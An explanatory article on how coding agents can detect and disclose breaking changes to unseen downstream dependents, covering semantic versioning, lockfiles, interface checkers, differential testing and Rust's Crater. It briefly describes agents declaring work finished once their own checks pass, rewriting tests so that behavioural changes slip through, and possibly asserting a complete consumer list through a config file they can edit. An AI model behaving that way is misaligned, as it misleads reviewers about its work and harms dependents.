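# How Coding Agents Should Detect and Disclose Effects on Downstream Dependents They Cannot See

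## What downstream dependents are and how a change reaches them

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks with little supervision. It reads code, edits files, runs commands and returns a finished change. It works in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. Copilot cloud agent, from the code-hosting company GitHub, is a typical example. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* describes how a developer assigns it a task and the agent then studies the repository, changes files, runs builds, tests and other automated checks, and opens a pull request. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch (a separate line of work) into the project's main branch. People can review the proposal before accepting it.

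Other software relies on much of the code that agents edit. Developers publish reusable code as packages, and other developers install those packages instead of writing their own logging or cryptography. Software that relies on the code being changed is a *downstream dependent*, and the library or service it relies on is the *provider*. An agent working on a provider can seldom read or run its dependents' code. A dependent whose code and tests the agent cannot access is an *unseen dependent*. What an agent owes to unseen dependents is an open question, and answers range from avoiding incompatible changes altogether to leaving dependents to deal with them. Answering it requires first knowing who these dependents are and when an edit in one repository becomes a problem in another.

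### Kinds of dependent

The easiest dependents to find are other packages, which are stored in public registries such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or crates.io for Rust. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes how a project gets the packages it uses. The project lists them in a specification file, and a package manager chooses a version of each, adds whatever those packages need in turn, and downloads them all.

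A project that names the provider in its own file is a direct dependent. A *transitive dependent* relies on the provider through another package, and the dependent's developers may never have heard of the provider. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and found that transitive dependencies were the largest single source of breaks in client code.

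Registries list packages, so they miss most applications. A company's payroll system, for example, may install a hundred public packages without being published itself. When npm explained its rules on removing packages, it noted that private applications that use a package do not count as its dependents because they never appear in the registry. A maintainer who finds no dependents listed for a package can conclude only that no published package uses it.

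With a web API, the provider is a running service and the dependents are its clients. A client sends requests over the network and reads fields from the responses. It has no copy of the provider's code and relies only on assumptions about the messages.

Forks and vendored copies, by contrast, hold all of the code. A *fork* is a copy of a repository that somebody develops separately and may still update from the original. Vendoring means copying a dependency's source into one's own project, so that builds read the local folder instead of the registry. Go's reference manual explains that a Go project can also use a fork in place of the original by adding a single `replace` line to its module file. The provider's changes don't reach a fork or vendored copy until somebody brings them over, and then a year of changes can arrive at once.

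### Why the agent's own checks pass

What a coding agent can read and change is partly a product decision. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot can change only one repository per run. By default, it can read context only from that repository, though the repository's settings can give it wider access. It runs tests in its own temporary environment, and each session lasts at most 59 minutes.

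According to the write-up of *brake*, a tool that checks API definitions for breaking changes, an agent treats its task as finished when the build, type checker, tests and linter (an automatic check for style and common errors) all pass, but these checks cover only the files the agent can see. In the write-up's example, an agent renames a field in a web response from `customer_id` to `customerId`, updates the code that produces it and the tests, and everything passes. Four services and a mobile app still read `customer_id`. Their tests would fail, but those tests are in other repositories and nobody runs them.

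The same write-up argues that agents are at a disadvantage because a person about to change a response has some memory of who reads it, while an agent starts each session without any. This is plausible, but the write-up offers no measurements to support it. GitHub already has a preview feature that stores what Copilot has learned about a repository, and an agent with good notes would be at less of a disadvantage.

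A constructed example shows the problem in more detail. Suppose that a small Python library, now at version 2.3.0, offers this function:

```python
def load_rates(path, strict=False):
    """Return the exchange rates in the file at path."""
```

The file has one currency per line, and the function returns a list of currencies with their rates. It skips any line it cannot parse, or raises an error if the caller passes `strict=True`. The documentation doesn't specify the order of the list, but it has always matched the order of the file. An agent now makes three separate changes.

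| Change | What the agent edits | What it does to the repository's own tests | What happens to an outside caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Renames `load_rates` to `read_rates` | Replaces the old name throughout | The program stops as soon as it tries to import the old name |
| B | Makes `strict=True` the default | Rewrites the test for malformed lines so that it expects an error | Nothing, until a file arrives with a bad line. Then the program stops where it used to carry on |
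| C | Swaps in a faster parser, which returns the rates alphabetically | Reorders the expected list in one test | No error at all. A program that takes the first entry as its base currency now converts everything from the wrong one |

All three pull requests pass every check. Updating a test to match an intended change is legitimate, routine work, and a reviewer would complain if the agent left the old test failing. But the tests the agent rewrote for B and C were the closest thing the repository had to a record of what callers relied on, and the commit that changed the behaviour also removed that record.

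### Interface breaks and behavioural breaks

A *breaking change* is a change to a provider that can make a dependent's existing code fail or behave differently. Many breaking changes affect no dependents, because none of them use the part that changed. A *manifesting break* is a breaking change that has made at least one dependent fail.

An *interface break* is visible in the declared names, parameters, types or fields, as in Change A. Chen and colleagues call these breaks "syntactic" and give a similar example from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, whose maintainers moved `tf.histogram_summary` to `tf.summary.histogram`. In web APIs, the equivalents are missing endpoints and altered fields. One study in the review covered 3,075 web APIs and found that 1,211 had removed a path without first marking it as deprecated (due for removal).

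A *behavioural break* changes what the code does without changing its declared interface. Change C is purely behavioural because it keeps the same name, parameters and result type. The review sorts 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Java libraries into 162 changed return values, 105 changes to which errors the code raises, and 29 changes to internal state or side effects. In one of its examples of a changed error, a method that used to return an empty value for a missing key now throws an exception.

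Change B has features of both. The new default is visible in the function's signature, so a program that compares signatures can find it. Yet every existing call remains valid, and the harm comes from what the function does with a bad line. Chen and colleagues in effect list changed defaults twice, once among Python's syntactic parameter changes and once as a separate behavioural category. The behavioural label fits B better, since a dependent's author would notice nothing until the program ran on a file with a bad line. A changed default can also improve results. When Scikit-Learn, another machine-learning library, changed the default of one setting from "auto" to "scale", accuracy in one example rose from 0.05 to 0.82, though anyone who had published the earlier figure would still have wanted to know about the change.

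Whether a break is syntactic or behavioural largely determines when it causes a visible failure. In a language such as Java, the compiler or linker rejects many syntactic breaks before the program runs. Python has no such step by default, so even the rename in Change A fails only when the program starts. Compilers in every language miss behavioural breaks, which appear only when a dependent runs the affected code and a test or a person notices the difference. Research has focused on syntactic breaks because they are easier to measure. Of the 21 studies in the review that deal with the nature of breaks, 18 examine syntactic ones and 9 examine behavioural ones. However, one large count of breaking changes in npm packages classed 1,034 of 1,519 as behavioural.

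### Version numbers and Hyrum's Law

Maintainers signal breaking changes mainly through version numbers. The dominant convention is *Semantic Versioning* (SemVer), and its rules are short. According to *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, the specification that GitHub cofounder Tom Preston-Werner originally wrote, a project must first declare a public API, meaning the functions and behaviour that users may rely on. Each release then carries a number of the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH:

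- The major number goes up for any backward-incompatible change to the public API.
- The minor number goes up for new, compatible functionality, and whenever the maintainer deprecates something.
- The patch number goes up for compatible bug fixes.

Two other rules matter for agents. Anything may change at any time while the major version number is 0. Nobody may change the contents of a version after its release, so every correction needs a new version number. The specification also advises marking a function as deprecated in at least one minor release before removing it in a major release.

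Under these rules, the rename in Change A calls for version 3.0.0. On the natural reading, so does the stricter default in Change B, because a call that used to succeed can now fail. But a maintainer who has always considered the silent skipping of bad lines a bug could call B a fix and release it as 2.3.1. In the related case where a release changed the API by accident, SemVer advises that a major version may be best if restoring the intended behaviour would affect many users, even if the change is strictly a fix.

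Change C looks harmless by the same rules. The order of the list was never part of the declared API, so 2.3.1 is a defensible version number, but the change still breaks the program that relied on the first entry. This is an example of *Hyrum's Law*, which Titus Winters named after his colleague Hyrum Wright, who worked for years on Google's core C++ libraries. Wright saw very simple library changes cause failures in distant systems and concluded that, with enough users, the contract stops mattering because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody." His fuller statement adds that users come to depend on things that aren't specified in any interface, such as speed, until the implementation has in effect become the interface.

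The standard illustration, from the book *Software Engineering at Google*, is close to Change C. It involves a hash table, a data structure that returns its contents in no guaranteed order. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, but programs still do, sometimes indirectly, as when a library puts the values into a network response and the recipient comes to depend on their sequence. Some languages deliberately shuffle the order to discourage this, but some code then uses the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers. maskray.me's *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) reports the same kind of dependence inside a compiler, where output can vary between builds because some step relied on hash order or on how a sorting routine happened to arrange equal elements.

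Google's engineers use the law to estimate how much difficulty a change will cause, which grows with the number of users and with how useful the accidental behaviour is. This helps an agent decide what to flag more than a literal reading would, since taken literally the law makes every edit a breaking change. By that measure, C deserves some thought because file order is easy to notice and convenient to use.

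### When a change reaches outsiders

Changes on an unmerged branch don't reach outsiders unless they deliberately fetch the branch, so the agent can rename, tighten and reorder freely there.

A merge to the main branch delivers the change to teams that build from the latest source, people who install directly from the repository, and forks when they next update. Some of these dependents are still pinned to a specific commit, so later merges don't reach them automatically. When a Go developer requests the `master` branch of a module, the Go command records a fixed version identifier containing a timestamp and a commit hash, which later merges do not change. An npm lockfile likewise records the exact commit of a dependency installed from a Git repository.

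Publishing a release carries the change much further, and how far depends on the *version ranges* that dependents accept. A dependent's specification file can pin one exact version or accept a range. In npm's notation, `~2.3.0` accepts patch releases, `^2.3.0` accepts minor releases as well, and `*` accepts anything. npm writes the caret form by default when a developer installs a package and saves it to the file. In a registry that works this way, a project with the default range will not receive the rename if the maintainer numbers it 3.0.0, but it will receive the reordering at 2.3.1 the next time its package manager chooses versions afresh. If somebody labels the stricter default a patch, the project will receive that too, because the range relies on the provider's numbering.

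*Lockfiles* delay a change's arrival. A lockfile is a generated file that records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency, so that the next build can use the same ones. Gamage and colleagues found that 81.4% of 4,859 established open-source projects across seven package managers keep a lockfile in the repository. The share was 99.7% for Go projects but only 0.9% for those using Gradle, a Java build tool that creates a lockfile only on request. Even when a project has a lockfile, npm's ordinary install command silently overrides it if it conflicts with the specification file. Only the stricter `npm ci` stops with an error.

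A lockfile also protects only the root project, the one where the install is run. npm does not publish a library's `package-lock.json` with the package, and it ignores any it finds below the root. Suppose a currency-conversion package locks the rates library at 2.3.0. Its developers keep getting 2.3.0, but an application that newly installs the package gets whatever version of the rates library the package's declared range allows. The package's tests can therefore keep passing while applications that use it break.

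Go instead selects, for each module, the highest minimum version that any part of the build requires, so publishing 2.3.1 doesn't change existing builds until someone asks for an upgrade. From major version 2 onward, the major version number is also part of the module's path, so an incompatible version has a new path and can coexist with the old one in the same program. If the rename were made in a Go module and correctly released as a new major version, it would reach only those who edited their import lines.

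Web API clients have none of these buffers. Once the provider deploys a new version, every client's next request gets the new behaviour, whatever versions the client has locked. If a web service returned the output of `load_rates`, deploying Change C would reorder the rates for every customer at once. A provider can soften this by keeping the old endpoint running alongside a new one, but clients cannot do this themselves.

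Different people often handle these stages. An agent's task usually ends at the pull request, while a maintainer may publish many merged changes together weeks later. The *brake* write-up notes that a check against the main branch misses anything already merged, even though a breaking change merged three weeks ago still affects everyone upgrading from the last release. Whoever picks the version number needs to know that one of those merges turned a tolerated input into an error. The agent that rewrote the test had that information, but by release time the diff may be the only record of it.

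### Taking a release back

Before publication, undoing a change costs one more commit. Afterwards the provider can discourage use of a version but can rarely remove it.

npm lets the owner of a newly created package unpublish it within 72 hours, provided that no other package in the public registry depends on it. After that the package must have no registry dependents, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and a single owner. Private applications do not count as registry dependents, so only the download limit offers them any cover. A version number, once used, is gone for good. Copies also spread quickly: in an older post about leaked secrets, npm put the number of registry mirrors at several thousand and the time to reach them at two to three seconds. For packages that fail the conditions npm recommends deprecation, which attaches a warning to the package and leaves it available, so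 that existing builds keep working.

Rust and Go also let maintainers withdraw a release only partially. In Rust, a maintainer can "yank" a release, which stops Cargo, the package manager, from selecting it for new projects or checkouts without a lockfile. Yanking deletes nothing, and projects that already locked the release can keep using it. Go's `retract` directive hides a version from upgrades and warns people who check for updates, but the version should stay available. Deleting the source may not remove it either, because Go's public mirror keeps copies where it can, even of releases whose whole repository has disappeared.

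The remaining option is to publish a new version. Under SemVer, a maintainer who has shipped an incompatible change as a minor release should restore compatibility in a new minor release and, where appropriate, tell users which version was at fault. The fix reaches dependents the same way the break did. Projects that took 2.3.1 automatically will take its replacement automatically, and those whose lockfile captured 2.3.1 will stay on it until somebody updates. A web service is easier to fix because redeploying the old code restores the old behaviour for every client at once, but this doesn't correct the invoices that a client has already sent out in the wrong currency.

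## First view: compare the new version with the old one

An agent that renames `customer_id` in a web response usually can't find out which services read that field, but on the first view it doesn't need to. Removing a field breaks every client that reads it. The agent can confirm the removal within its own repository by comparing the current API description with the earlier one in the Git history, which records what the provider promised.

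*brake* claims only that the comparison shows a change would break a client relying on the old contract, not that any such client exists. Accepting this weaker claim lets the agent run the check before it commits anything, without network access, credentials or a list of dependents.

The check also replaces a judgement that people make badly. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of developers on binary compatibility, which is whether already compiled code will still run against a new version. Only about 60% of answers were correct, and even self-rated experts could not answer reliably.

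This comparison requires a copy of the old version. An agent working from a shallow clone, which omits most of the project's history, may have no release tags to compare against. *brake* reports a failure in that case, but a script without this check could report no changes.

### From two versions to a version number

Interface comparison takes four steps. Applied to Change A, which renamed `load_rates` to `read_rates`, they go like this:

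1. Extract the public surface of each version, meaning every name, parameter, type and field that outsiders may use. The old surface contains `load_rates(path, strict=False)` and the new one contains `read_rates(path, strict=False)`.
2. Match the elements of the two surfaces, usually by full name. Neither function has a partner, so the tool records one removal and one addition.
3. Classify each difference as breaking or compatible. The removal breaks callers and the addition does not.
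4. Derive the version number from the most serious difference. One breaking difference turns 2.3.0 into 3.0.0.

Step 1 is harder than it looks because outside code is not always meant to rely on everything it can reach. Python does not enforce privacy, and developers mark internal functions only by starting their names with an underscore. *cargo semver checks 2025 year in review* describes subtler cases in Rust, found in work on cargo-semver-checks, a tool that looks for breaking changes in Rust packages before release. A Rust trait is a set of methods that a type can implement. Adding a required method normally breaks every outside type that implements the trait, but if the trait is "sealed", outsiders cannot implement it and the addition breaks no outside code.

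Matching by name also makes a rename look like an unrelated deletion and addition. Protocol Buffers (protobuf), a format for defining the messages that services exchange, gives each field a permanent number, so a checker can match fields by number and recognize renames.

The tool detects Change B, which made `strict=True` the default, only if step 1 extracts default values as well as names and types. The company Buf makes a protobuf checker with four levels of strictness, and its *Rules and categories* lists a changed default as a break at all four, because the sender and receiver may then interpret the same data differently.

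Change C, the parser that returns the rates alphabetically, leaves the two surfaces identical. Interface comparison passes it as 2.3.1.

### Which way the data flows

Removals are easy to classify. For a changed element, compatibility depends on whether dependents send it or receive it. A compatible new version accepts at least every request that the old one accepted, and its responses still supply everything that the old one guaranteed. If *A* is the set of requests that a version accepts and *R* is the set of responses it may give to the old requests, then compatibility requires *A*<sub>old</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>new</sub> and *R*<sub>new</sub> ⊆ *R*<sub>old</sub>.

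The same edit can therefore be safe in one direction and breaking in the other. Suppose that a payments API has a `note` field and a `status` field:

| Edit | If clients send the field | If clients receive the field |
|---|---|---|
| Make an optional `note` required | Breaks clients that leave it out | Safe |
| Make a required `note` optional | Safe | Breaks clients that always expect it |
| Add `on_hold` to the permitted values of `status` | Safe | Can break clients written for the old values |

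Adding a new field to a response is usually safe too, but only if the old contract allowed extra fields and clients ignore the ones they don't recognise. Chen and colleagues describe a case from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which responses began to include a new `ipTags` property before it was documented. Clients that could not parse an unknown field broke, even though they still received everything they had before.

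The rule also applies to functions, with arguments in place of requests and return values in place of responses. Change B is breaking because a plain call no longer accepts some files it used to accept. Change C satisfies both conditions because the documentation already allowed an alphabetical list.

### Checkers in use

Cargo-semver-checks reads a machine-readable form of the documentation that Rust's own tools generate. It has one rule, or lint, for each kind of break. The *cargo semver checks 2025 year in review* counts 242 lints at the end of 2025, up from 120 a year earlier. Some are very specific, such as a group for methods that previously only read an object but now need permission to modify it. The project tests every lint on pairs of identical packages as well as on old and new versions, because any finding on an identical pair must be a false alarm. Testing on identical pairs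 has caught about a dozen subtle bugs.

The tool's largest gap at the end of 2025 was that it did not check types, so a function that took an integer and now takes a string could pass. Users request this check more than any other, but doing it directly would mean reimplementing much of the Rust compiler. The project has instead begun to generate "witnesses", small programs that use the old interface, so that the compiler can show whether they still build. The Rust Project's goal for 2026 is to have `cargo publish` flag breaking changes in non-major releases and let the maintainer either choose a major version or explicitly override the warning. The Rust Project lists more kinds of lint among the things the tool still needs.

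Even with that gap, the tool catches breaks that expert reviewers miss. Rust's standard library adopted it in 2026, and *protecting the rust stdlib from breakage* describes earlier accidental breaks that the tool can now detect. In July 2022, an internal fix to some iterators accidentally removed two markers, `Send` and `Sync`, which let other code use a type across threads. The compiler works out these markers from a type's contents, so there was no deleted line for a reviewer to notice. The post's author reviewed each accident and did not expect to have spotted any of them unaided.

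Elm, a language for web applications, goes further and enforces the result. According to the README for Elm's package site, people make mistakes with version numbers, so the tooling works them out from the API.

A thread on Elm's forum, *Major change to package, but not the interface*, shows where this goes wrong. A maintainer had updated the regular expression inside a parsing library and thought the change could break users' code. No types had changed, so Elm required 7.0.1 and rejected the maintainer's 8.0.0. Another user's workaround was to publish a minor release containing a dummy function and then remove the function, which forces a major version. A third person recommended deliberately changing the API whenever behaviour breaks, so that compiler errors lead users to the affected calls. That is sensible advice for an agent with unseen dependents too, although it means every dependent's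 code must be edited, even where the new behaviour would have done no harm.

Buf's protobuf checker lets the maintainer choose which kinds of compatibility to check. Buf's *Detecting breaking changes* explains that renaming a field leaves the binary message format intact but breaks the source code that clients generate from the schema, while changing a field from `int32` to `string` breaks both. The most lenient of the checker's four levels covers only the binary format, the next adds JSON, and the two strictest add generated code. So a change from `int32` to `int64` passes the most lenient level and fails the other three. Buf recommends the two strictest levels to anyone who shares schemas with clients they don't control, and the strictest to anyone unsure. Both recommendations apply to an agent that cannot see its dependents.

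The company Tufin offers a similar checker, oasdiff, for web APIs described in OpenAPI, the usual format for documenting endpoints and fields. Teams can add their own checks to it.

### *brake* and declared consumers

*brake* applies the same kind of comparison to OpenAPI, protobuf and GraphQL (a query language for web APIs), with coding agents in mind. What follows relies on its author's account, which describes the design and includes no measurements of how agents behave when using it.

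The design starts from which questions a tool can answer without leaving the repository:

| Question | What the tool must read | Answerable offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Is `customer_id` still in the response? | Two versions of the API description | Yes |
| Has a new required parameter appeared? | Two versions of the API description | Yes |
| Does the web checkout read `customer_id`? | A file in which the checkout team lists what it uses | Yes, if the repository contains that file |
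| Does anybody read `customer_id`? | Every repository that might | No |

A tool can confirm that something is present by finding it once. To confirm that something is absent, it has to have looked everywhere.

The third row depends on *consumer-driven contracts*, in which the team behind a client records the requests it sends and the response fields it needs, often as a by-product of its own tests. Pact, a common tool for this, stores the contract in a JSON file called a pact. Teams normally replay a pact against the running provider to see whether the real responses still satisfy it. *brake* instead checks the pact against the API description without running the provider. It applies the request and response rule, with the client's expectations in place of the old version. This works even on the first commit of an API, when there is no old version to compare.

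With a declaration in place, the tool reports specifically that removing `customer_id` breaks `web-checkout`, and cites the line of the pact that mentions the field. How far to trust this depends on the declaration. A GraphQL query lists exactly the fields it reads. A pact covers only what the client's tests exercised, and may list too much if somebody pasted in a whole response. The accuracy of a handwritten list depends on its author. The tool doesn't check whether the declarations are up to date, but it prints a fingerprint of each file so that a reviewer can tell when one has changed.

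Agents can also query the declarations before they edit, using `who_consumes`, which takes an endpoint or field and returns its declared consumers. An agent that learns that two named services read a field might add the new name beside the old one, instead of writing a rename and then having to undo it. This is the most appealing part of the design, but it has not been tested yet. The author acknowledges that the query might only mean that agents are blocked slightly earlier.

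An empty answer to `who_consumes` means only that nobody has declared a use of the field, which may still have many readers. The tool repeats this wherever it can return an empty answer, because an agent may take an empty list as permission. A person who sees no output from a check may notice that something looks odd, but an agent is more likely to report that the work is finished, so every check returns one of three verdicts. *Clean* means that the check made the comparison and found no break, *findings* means that it found at least one, and *unavailable* means that it could not reach an answer. If the check could read only part of a file, it lists the unread part under a separate heading, and an empty list of findings does not count as a pass.

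One optional setting goes against this caution by downgrading a break to a warning when no declared consumer uses the affected element. A team must first assert that its list of consumers is complete. *brake* cannot verify this, and it includes that assumption in each downgraded finding. The setting could suit a company that keeps all its services in one repository. For a public API, the assertion would nearly always be false, but an agent with write access to the configuration file could still make it.

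### Running both versions on the same input

Since none of these checkers can find Change C, the remaining option is to run the code. *Differential testing* runs the old and new versions on identical inputs and compares what happens. This short program is enough to expose all three changes:

```python
from rates import load_rates

with open("sample.txt", "w") as f:
    f.write("USD 1.00\nEUR 0.92\nn/a\n")

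print(load_rates("sample.txt"))
```

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.3.0 | `[('USD', 1.0), ('EUR', 0.92)]` |
| After A | Error: cannot import `load_rates` |
| After B | Error: cannot parse the third line |
| After C | `[('EUR', 0.92), ('USD', 1.0)]` |

Whether the comparison reveals a difference depends mostly on the input. If the file had contained only valid lines, already in alphabetical order, B and C would both have passed.

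Language models are now fairly good at choosing such inputs. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool that finds the functions changed in a pull request and has a model write tests that reach them. Reaching them is often the hard part, because a changed function may be internal. In one example from marshmallow, a Python data-validation library, the change was in `_run_validator`, which users never call. The tool traced the calls backwards to a public function, `validate`, and told the model to start from there. It then measured which changed lines the tests had run in both versions, and asked for more tests until it had covered all of those lines or stopped making progress. The tool counts a behavioural difference when only one version raises an error, when both raise errors of different types, or when both finish with different outputs.

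The tests exposed a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from popular Python projects. Some of the others may not have changed any behaviour. Because the tests reach changed code through public functions, a dependent could also observe the differences they find. The study left out pull requests that touched more than three source files, so large agent-written changes may be harder to test.

Most of these differences are intentional, since most pull requests are meant to change behaviour. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that tries to pick out the accidental ones. It writes tests for the changed functions, runs them on both versions, and repeats any test that shows a difference in case the result was random. It then gives a language model the pull request's title, description and commit messages, and asks whether the author intended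 the difference.

Two pull requests to SciPy, a scientific computing library, show the difference between unintended and intended changes. The first was described only as adding support for more array types to an entropy function, but it also changed the result for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Testora classified this change as unintended, and the maintainers had merged it without noticing. The second was meant to improve the precision of the `logsumexp` function, and Testora classified its change from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438 as intended.

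Testora was right about 58% of the differences it labelled unintended, and it caught 60% of the unintended ones. Pradel reported 13 regressions to developers, who confirmed 10. The model cost an average of $0.003 per pull request, so an agent could afford to check every change, though each check took about 12 minutes. These figures date from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. When Hu and colleagues gave Testora their own tests, it found regressions that earlier approaches had missed.

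Better models won't fix a more basic problem, which is that Testora looks for unintended changes, but intended changes also break dependents. If Change B arrives in a pull request titled "Make strict parsing the default", the new error is plainly intended, and Testora would drop a difference that dependents' maintainers need to know about. Even the `logsumexp` improvement would fail a dependent's test that compared results to the last digit. Testora's verdict on Change C would probably depend on whether the description mentioned alphabetical order. An agent working on behalf of dependents should therefore keep the whole list of differences. The unintended ones are probably bugs to fix, and the intended ones should be reflected in the version number and listed in the changelog.

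*BreakGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach from the dependent's side. It generates tests for every place where a client calls a library, including calls to functions whose signatures haven't changed.

### How accurate the detectors are

In their comparison of detection methods, Chen and colleagues say that static analysis, which examines code without running it, finds 95–98% of syntactic breaks. They say that dynamic analysis, which runs the code, finds 96% of behavioural breaks. The figure for dynamic analysis is much weaker evidence than the one for static analysis.

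The figure for syntactic breaks holds for good tools in languages with declared types. Among Java checkers alone, detection rates in the review range from 65.58% for japicmp to 98.70% for Sigtest. For Python, AexPy found 86.9% of known breaking changes, and 93.5% of its reports were correct. One JavaScript tool, which had to infer types from running programs, found 14 of 176 breaking changes. The Java checkers also flag far more breaks than stop a dependent from compiling, because they count every removed element, even if no one used it.

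The 96% detection rate for behavioural breaks comes from testing one Java tool, GILESI, on breaks that researchers had planted. GILESI records every call between a client and a library while the client's tests run, then compares the recordings for the old and new versions of the library. The clients' tests alone caught 89% of the same breaks. Both results require the clients' tests, which an agent doesn't have when it can't see the dependents. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the learning-based or hybrid approaches they surveyed reliably detects behavioural changes that leave the types unchanged.

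Behavioural breaks that cause errors are easier to find than those that change a value. In one study in the review, about 59% of the breaks that showed up in client tests caused an error, as Change B does, and about 41% produced a wrong value, as Change C does. A generated test can detect a new error even when the right answer is unknown. Evaluating a changed value requires deciding whether the new result is a fault or an improvement, which researchers call the *oracle problem*. No general procedure can prove that two programs always behave the same, so a clean differential test shows only that the tested inputs revealed no difference.

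The library's old tests are one good source of inputs that an agent can use with almost no effort. Of the 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Java libraries that the review covers, 267 came with edits to the library's own tests. An agent can restore the old test files from Git, run them against the new code and list what fails. This brings back the test for malformed lines in Change B and the test with the original order in Change C. In Change A, every test that imports the old name fails at once. Chen and colleagues warn that test edits are a noisy signal, and some of the failures will come from tests that checked internal details no dependent could reach. But the agent has just rewritten those tests, so it is well placed to identify which ones checked behaviour a caller could see.

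## Second view: find the dependents and run their tests

On the second view, an agent should find real dependents, build them against the new version and run their tests before it calls the work finished. The dependents' code, much of which is public, shows what they actually rely on, while the library's old tests record what its maintainers expected them to rely on.

Change C, the faster parser that returns exchange rates alphabetically, is the best example of why dependents' tests are worth running. A differential test can detect the new order but can't show whether any dependent relies on the old one. If an invoicing package takes the first entry as its base currency and has a test for the result, running that test shows in seconds whether the new order breaks the package.

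Checking real dependents can also show that an alarming change is harmless. Removing a function is a breaking change by definition, but if none of the dependents called it, a new major version needlessly makes their maintainers decide whether to upgrade. If a test does fail, the agent has a concrete case to study and often a maintainer to contact.

### Listing the dependents

An agent can start with package registries, where each package's metadata names its dependencies. Reversing those links gives a provider's direct dependents, and repeating the step gives the transitive ones. GitHub builds a similar graph from the specification files and lockfiles in public repositories, which adds many applications that aren't published as packages. Both graphs miss private code, vendored copies and scripts that use a package without declaring it. They also list many dependents that the change can't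 affect. Chen and colleagues cite studies showing that transitive dependencies often contain code the client never reaches.

Code search narrows the list to projects that mention the changed function. An agent could search public code for `load_rates` and read each call to see whether the caller depends on order. Search works badly for a function with a common name such as `get`, and it misses callers that go through a wrapper with a different name. Most search indexes also cover only a repository's main branch.

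For a web API, the provider's request logs are better than either, because they also record private clients. A log typically shows which customer's key called which endpoint, with what parameters and how often, but not what the client did with the response. Unless clients use GraphQL or have declared the fields they need, the log can't distinguish a client that reads `customer_id` from one that ignores it, because both send the same request. Thirty days of logs can also miss an annual tax job. Coding agents seldom have access to production logs, which often hold personal data, but a person with access could count the calls for them. Libraries that run on other people's machines usually have only download counts.

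### How Rust's Crater works

The largest public system of this kind is Crater, which the Rust project uses to test changes to its compiler and standard library. According to rustc-dev-guide's *Crater*, it compiles and tests every package, or "crate", on crates.io, plus some projects from GitHub. A run goes like this:

1. Somebody builds a complete compiler that includes the proposed change.
2. The team chooses how much to run. A check run only asks whether each project still compiles, and takes three or four days. A run that also builds the projects, with or without running their tests, takes five or six.
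3. Crater processes every project with the old compiler and again with the new one. A project that passed before and fails now is a regression. One that failed both times reveals nothing about the change.
4. People sort the regressions. Rust Forge's *Triaging Crater Runs* describes how they group failures by root cause with the help of scripts, read logs to separate genuine failures from spurious ones, and file one issue for each cause.

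Running the old version first matters because many public projects are already broken. Without that baseline, an agent would blame its own change for failures that predate it.

TKanX's *fix(resolve): Warn on Self-Type Lifetime Elision for Non-Self Types* (2026) proposed a new compiler warning in March 2026. A Crater check run of the change covered 857,798 projects and found 1,095 regressions (0.13%), plus 6,184 results that Crater classed as spurious. Most of the projects must have come from GitHub, because *state of the rust ecosystem* (2025) had counted only 200,650 crates on crates.io five months earlier. Runs can be quicker than the guide's averages. Crater's *beta-1.96-1* (2026) records an April 2026 run that included tests and took about 56 hours.

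Crater can also test a library. Crater's *bot usage* documents an option that makes every project in a run use a given crate from a chosen Git branch. An agent that builds something similar for its own provider should test the change under a version number that the dependent accepts. If the agent has already renumbered the rates library to 3.0.0, a dependent that accepts `^2.3.0` will keep installing the old release, and its tests will pass without running the new code.

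Other languages make this harder. In *My randline project is tested by Crater*, a maintainer whose project was included in a Crater run says Rust's standard build and test commands make Crater possible, and considers a similar system impossible for Python, where every project runs its tests differently. That was a fair judgement of a fixed script, but a coding agent can read a project's instructions and work out how to run its tests, so the obstacle is now mostly cost.

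Running dependents' tests still takes considerable time. If installing a dependent and testing it against both versions takes two minutes, an agent testing them one at a time can finish fewer than 30 within Copilot's 59-minute session limit. A shorter list helps. For WaffleLapkin's *Implement IntoIterator* (2024), a proposed addition to the standard library, the team reused a list of projects from another pull request, and the June 2026 run covered 14,685 projects and found four regressions. Hardware is less of a problem than time. *Mom, can I have a crater run?*, one developer's self-hosted alternative, needs less than 1 GB of memory for the average container. It also isolates each build, as an agent must, because testing a package involves running code written by strangers.

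Crater is much weaker on behavioural breaks than the argument from Change C suggests. According to Rust Forge, compiler failures are usually genuine and test failures are mostly spurious, and a release-team member said at a 2024 meeting that the team usually ignores test failures. This is sensible when tests fail at random across hundreds of thousands of projects, but it means the team would usually overlook a test failure from a dependent that still compiles but now gets its rates in the wrong order. An agent testing 30 dependents can rerun each failed test and read the log.

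### The `time` breakage

In July 2024, Rust 1.80.0 stopped older versions of `time`, a very popular crate for dates and times, from compiling. DevClass' *Rust 1.80.0 breaks existing code such as time crate* reported more than 5,000 affected crates and quoted a developer who called the release "below the level of stability and reliability that Rust should have." The Rust team had known about the failure for months before the release, according to the project's records.

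The change only added a way to collect items into a `Box<str>`, a type of string. Rust lets programmers leave a type for the compiler to work out, and the old `time` code didn't specify what type its `Box` held. The compiler could work this out when only one type fitted, but the change added a second possibility, so the compiler reported an error.

A commit in the Rust repository shows that contributors had to upgrade the compiler's own copy of `time` from 0.3.34 to 0.3.36 before they could merge the change, so the compiler was the first dependent to break. When a user reported the problem in Rust's *Type inference regression on nightly-2024-05-20*, a contributor replied that the breakage was known and that updating `time` would fix it. Another contributor pointed out that Rust's rules permit this sort of break, but asked whether the library team had discussed its extent, since someone had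 suggested "maybe a crater run" and the change had been merged without one.

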